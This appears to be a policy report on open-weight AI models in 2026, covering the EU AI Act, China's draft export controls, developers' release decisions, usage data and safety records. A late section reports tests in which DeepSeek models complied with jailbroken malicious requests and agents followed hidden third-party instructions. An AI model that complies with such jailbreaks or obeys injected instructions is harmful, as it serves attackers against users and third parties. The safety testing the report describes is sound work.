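The EU's AI Act exempts some open-weight models from part of its rules. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under Article 53, the developer then doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on the model. Under Article 54, a foreign developer of such a model doesn't need a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

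The license has to be genuinely open. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licenses that allow only research or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama probably didn't qualify, although Meta called it open source. Many Chinese models are more likely to qualify because their developers use standard licenses with very few conditions.

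These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, the category for the most capable models. A frontier developer therefore can't avoid the Act's safety duties by publishing such a model's weights, and publishing a smaller model's weights could save it only a little money on paperwork.

Uncertainty about this category may even discourage open release. If the Commission added an open model to the category after its release, the developer would struggle to reduce the risks or report serious incidents, because thousands of people could already be running copies it couldn't monitor. With a closed model, the developer could change the service or withdraw it from Europe.

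### China's draft export controls

Chinese open-weight developers also faced serious uncertainty in 2026. In June, officials began closed-door talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about restricting foreign access to China's best models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank, thought Beijing was torn between spreading Chinese models widely and limiting the danger from their hacking abilities.

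This uncertainty did not stop every developer from publishing before the government decided. Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched its open-weight Kimi K3 on July 16, in the middle of the talks.

On October 16 the government published draft controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to a model through an API. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The government invited comments until November 15 but required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

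In an interview published by ifeng as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licensing, with approval almost as soon as a company applied. A Chinese developer might therefore find it easier to release a restricted model openly than to license it privately to one foreign company.

That makes little sense if the government only wants to keep dangerous technology in China, but it also wants Chinese models to spread. The spokesperson said the controls would keep AI safe and under human control, and also encourage openness and sharing. The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. It is unclear how officials would apply this to a general-purpose model that is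 good at both, or whether such a model could still get automatic approval.

The draft does settle some questions. According to an account affiliated with state television, republished as Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, it includes numerical tests, such as whether a model took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, has more than two trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten in ability. A company can count calculations and parameters in advance, but it can't be sure how a model will rank, because that depends on what competitors release. Companies now mainly want to know whether clearer compliance instructions will follow, according to the same account.

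DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that the temporary rule didn't delay the best-known developers for long. But the information came from a state-linked account, and it doesn't show how a smaller company would fare.

### Why developers changed course

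Meta was the best-known American supporter of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an open letter that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so publishing Llama cost it less than it would cost a company that relied on those sales. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system the way it had depended on Apple's phones.

A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta released the closed model Muse Spark, followed in October by Muse Wonder, which it called its most capable model. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter didn't mention unclear law, though Meta had often complained about it in Europe.

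Commercial reasons seem at least as important as safety. Developers had received Llama 4 badly in April 2025, and Meta was planning to spend more than $100 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026. A company spending that much has an obvious reason to sell its best models instead of giving them away. The Trump administration was also encouraging developers to do the opposite and publish open-weight models, in an AI Action Plan that came out a week before Zuckerberg's 2025 letter.

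OpenAI moved in the opposite direction under the same American law. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC that competition from Chinese open models was a factor in the decision. OpenAI kept its most capable models closed, so it could compete for developers who wanted open weights without giving up its main source of revenue.

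OpenAI's preparations show how a developer can be careful with an open release. It postponed the launch for more safety tests, and Altman pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back after releasing them. Its researchers then retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version didn't reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework classed as high risk.

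Chinese developers had other reasons to publish their models' weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) traces the trend to late 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT left Chinese companies scrambling to catch up. Open weights suit a company with few chips because customers can run the model without using the company's hardware. They also appeal to foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China. Yasir Atalan, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were switching because of cost, capability and the availability of open-source models. Chinese cities also compete to attract AI developers with subsidies and vouchers for computing time, according to Lawfare.

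Baidu is a useful test of whether the law affected release decisions. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Baidu announced that it would publish its next ERNIE models, and it did so that June. Chinese rules on releasing models had changed little since Li's remarks, but Baidu faced very different competition. Under the same government and rules, Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, closed.

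### Customers before and after the June shutdown

One day after Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5, Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model for long tasks such as programming. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and drew attention to GLM-5.2's openness. Zhipu's shares rose, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said investors immediately saw the opening Anthropic had created. The rise in share price reflects investors' expectations but doesn't show what customers did. Zhipu must have developed GLM-5.2 well before it knew about the shutdown.

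The best usage data come from companies that pass requests from many customers to many models. They count the tokens of text that each model reads and writes. One of them, OpenRouter, is a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, and Chinese models were already gaining there long before June:

- Chinese models first overtook American ones in weekly tokens in February 2026, according to Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*.
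- They have led every week since about early May. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* counted 30 weeks in a row up to November 22.
- American companies had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since February 8, with a peak of 46%, CNBC reported on July 7. As Quartz (2026) summarizes the report, the average over the previous 12 months was 11%.

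The shutdown may still have accelerated the trend. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites Bloomberg figures that put the American companies' share at 63% in early July. But CNBC's highest figure for almost the same period was 46%. The two reports probably used different counting methods, so comparing them can't show that the share jumped.

Vercel, an American company that helps developers build and run websites and apps, offers a second test. Its AI Gateway also connects applications to many models, and it publishes monthly figures. Its open-weight category counts four developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, all of them Chinese:

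| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The share of tokens had passed 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026), so it kept climbing for months after the government lifted its order. Some customers may have feared another shutdown, but the growth doesn't look like a temporary reaction to losing access. DeepSeek's share had also risen before the order, from under 1% of tokens in April to 17% in May (Vercel, 2026).

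Google lost far more of this traffic than Anthropic did, even though the government hadn't suspended any of Google's models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, with most of its July loss going to DeepSeek. Anthropic's share fell only from 32% in June to 30% in July.

Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). It returned to 65% in July. The shutdown could have caused the dip, but Anthropic's share had been about as low in April.

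When Fable 5 came back on July 1, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Many of the original users evidently didn't resume. Vercel doesn't report where they went, and they could have switched to another Anthropic model. Fable 5 had been available for only four days before the shutdown, so its first users may just have been trying it out.

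Use of GLM-5.2 grew in the same weeks, with daily tokens on Vercel rising about fiftyfold between June 16 and the end of the month. But a newly launched model starts from almost nothing, so growth this large would not be surprising even without a shutdown. GLM-5.2 also cost about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that customers could still buy.

### Cheap tokens and expensive ones

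In August, open-weight models processed 56% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for 14% of estimated spending. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculated from these shares that closed models cost about 7.8 times as much per token on average. The calculation divides each group's share of spending by its share of tokens, then compares the results. Vercel estimates spending from list prices, so customers with discounts may have paid less.

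Token counts are a better guide than spending to how much text a developer's models handle, and perhaps to how far a flaw in them could spread, while spending is a better guide to who can afford to train the next frontier model. Anthropic was still far ahead in August by that measure, with 64% of total spending (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

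Token counts can also exaggerate how much work a model does. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as an earlier Kimi model because Moonshot designed it for long tasks. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that about 90% of the volume for one popular DeepSeek model came from rereading text it had already processed, which costs very little.

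Customers usually cite price as their reason for switching. OpenRouter's Justin Summerville told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. Lindy, a start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June, and ifeng's *Claude等AI失宠* (2026) reports that its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months. The timing is consistent with a response to the shutdown, but the explanation given is cost. Some customers who left a closed American model for a cheaper one also stayed with the same developer. In August, nine in ten teams that used Fable 5 cut back, and more of them switched to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 than to any other model.

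OpenRouter and Vercel probably also attract customers who compare prices and switch. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider, and neither set of figures includes those purchases. Spending data from Ramp, which manages business expenses, show a much smaller shift. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of Ramp's American customers that spent money on AI were paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5% in January. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

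### Were the developers that gained less careful?

DeepSeek, which gained the most in Vercel's figures, got an F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index, while Google DeepMind got a C. By that measure, a lot of activity moved to a less careful developer. Z.ai got a D-, and the index didn't grade Moonshot or MiniMax. Developers get higher grades for disclosing more, so tests of the models themselves are a useful check.

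In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times more likely than agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions that a third party had hidden in their tasks. The center had a stake in the outcome, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which presented the results as proof of American superiority. But the difference is very large, and outsiders can repeat the tests because DeepSeek published the weights.

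These results show weak safeguards in 2025, not necessarily in the newer DeepSeek models that customers adopted in 2026. They also don't prove that DeepSeek ignored safety. That same month, DeepSeek published its own safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* and acknowledged that people could jailbreak the model or retrain it to remove its protections.

RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. If that is right, Z.ai's open release gave everyone permanent access to an ability that Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. However, finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack, and a Brookings researcher told CNBC that Chinese models were six to nine months behind the American frontier. Defenders can also use an open model to find and fix flaws.

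Moonshot provides the best evidence on the other side. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot made the model less capable in order to make it safer, which is close to the definition of a good safety culture. It published the weights on November 4.

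Removing material from the training data also makes more sense for an open-weight model than teaching it to refuse, because a user can fairly easily train a model to stop refusing but has to supply any knowledge it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of several small models. The models resisted being taught that knowledge, even after 300 million tokens of training on such text. They could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request.

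This method probably works less well for hacking, which relies on general programming skill. Even after reducing the danger, Moonshot published a model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was much better at hacking than its predecessor, scoring 81% compared with 33%.

Moonshot may also have been responding to the government. The launch came a week after China proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code. A week isn't long enough to retrain a large model, but officials had been discussing controls with leading Chinese developers since June. If Moonshot removed the material because it expected a rule and didn't know how strict it would be, uncertainty made an open-weight developer more careful.
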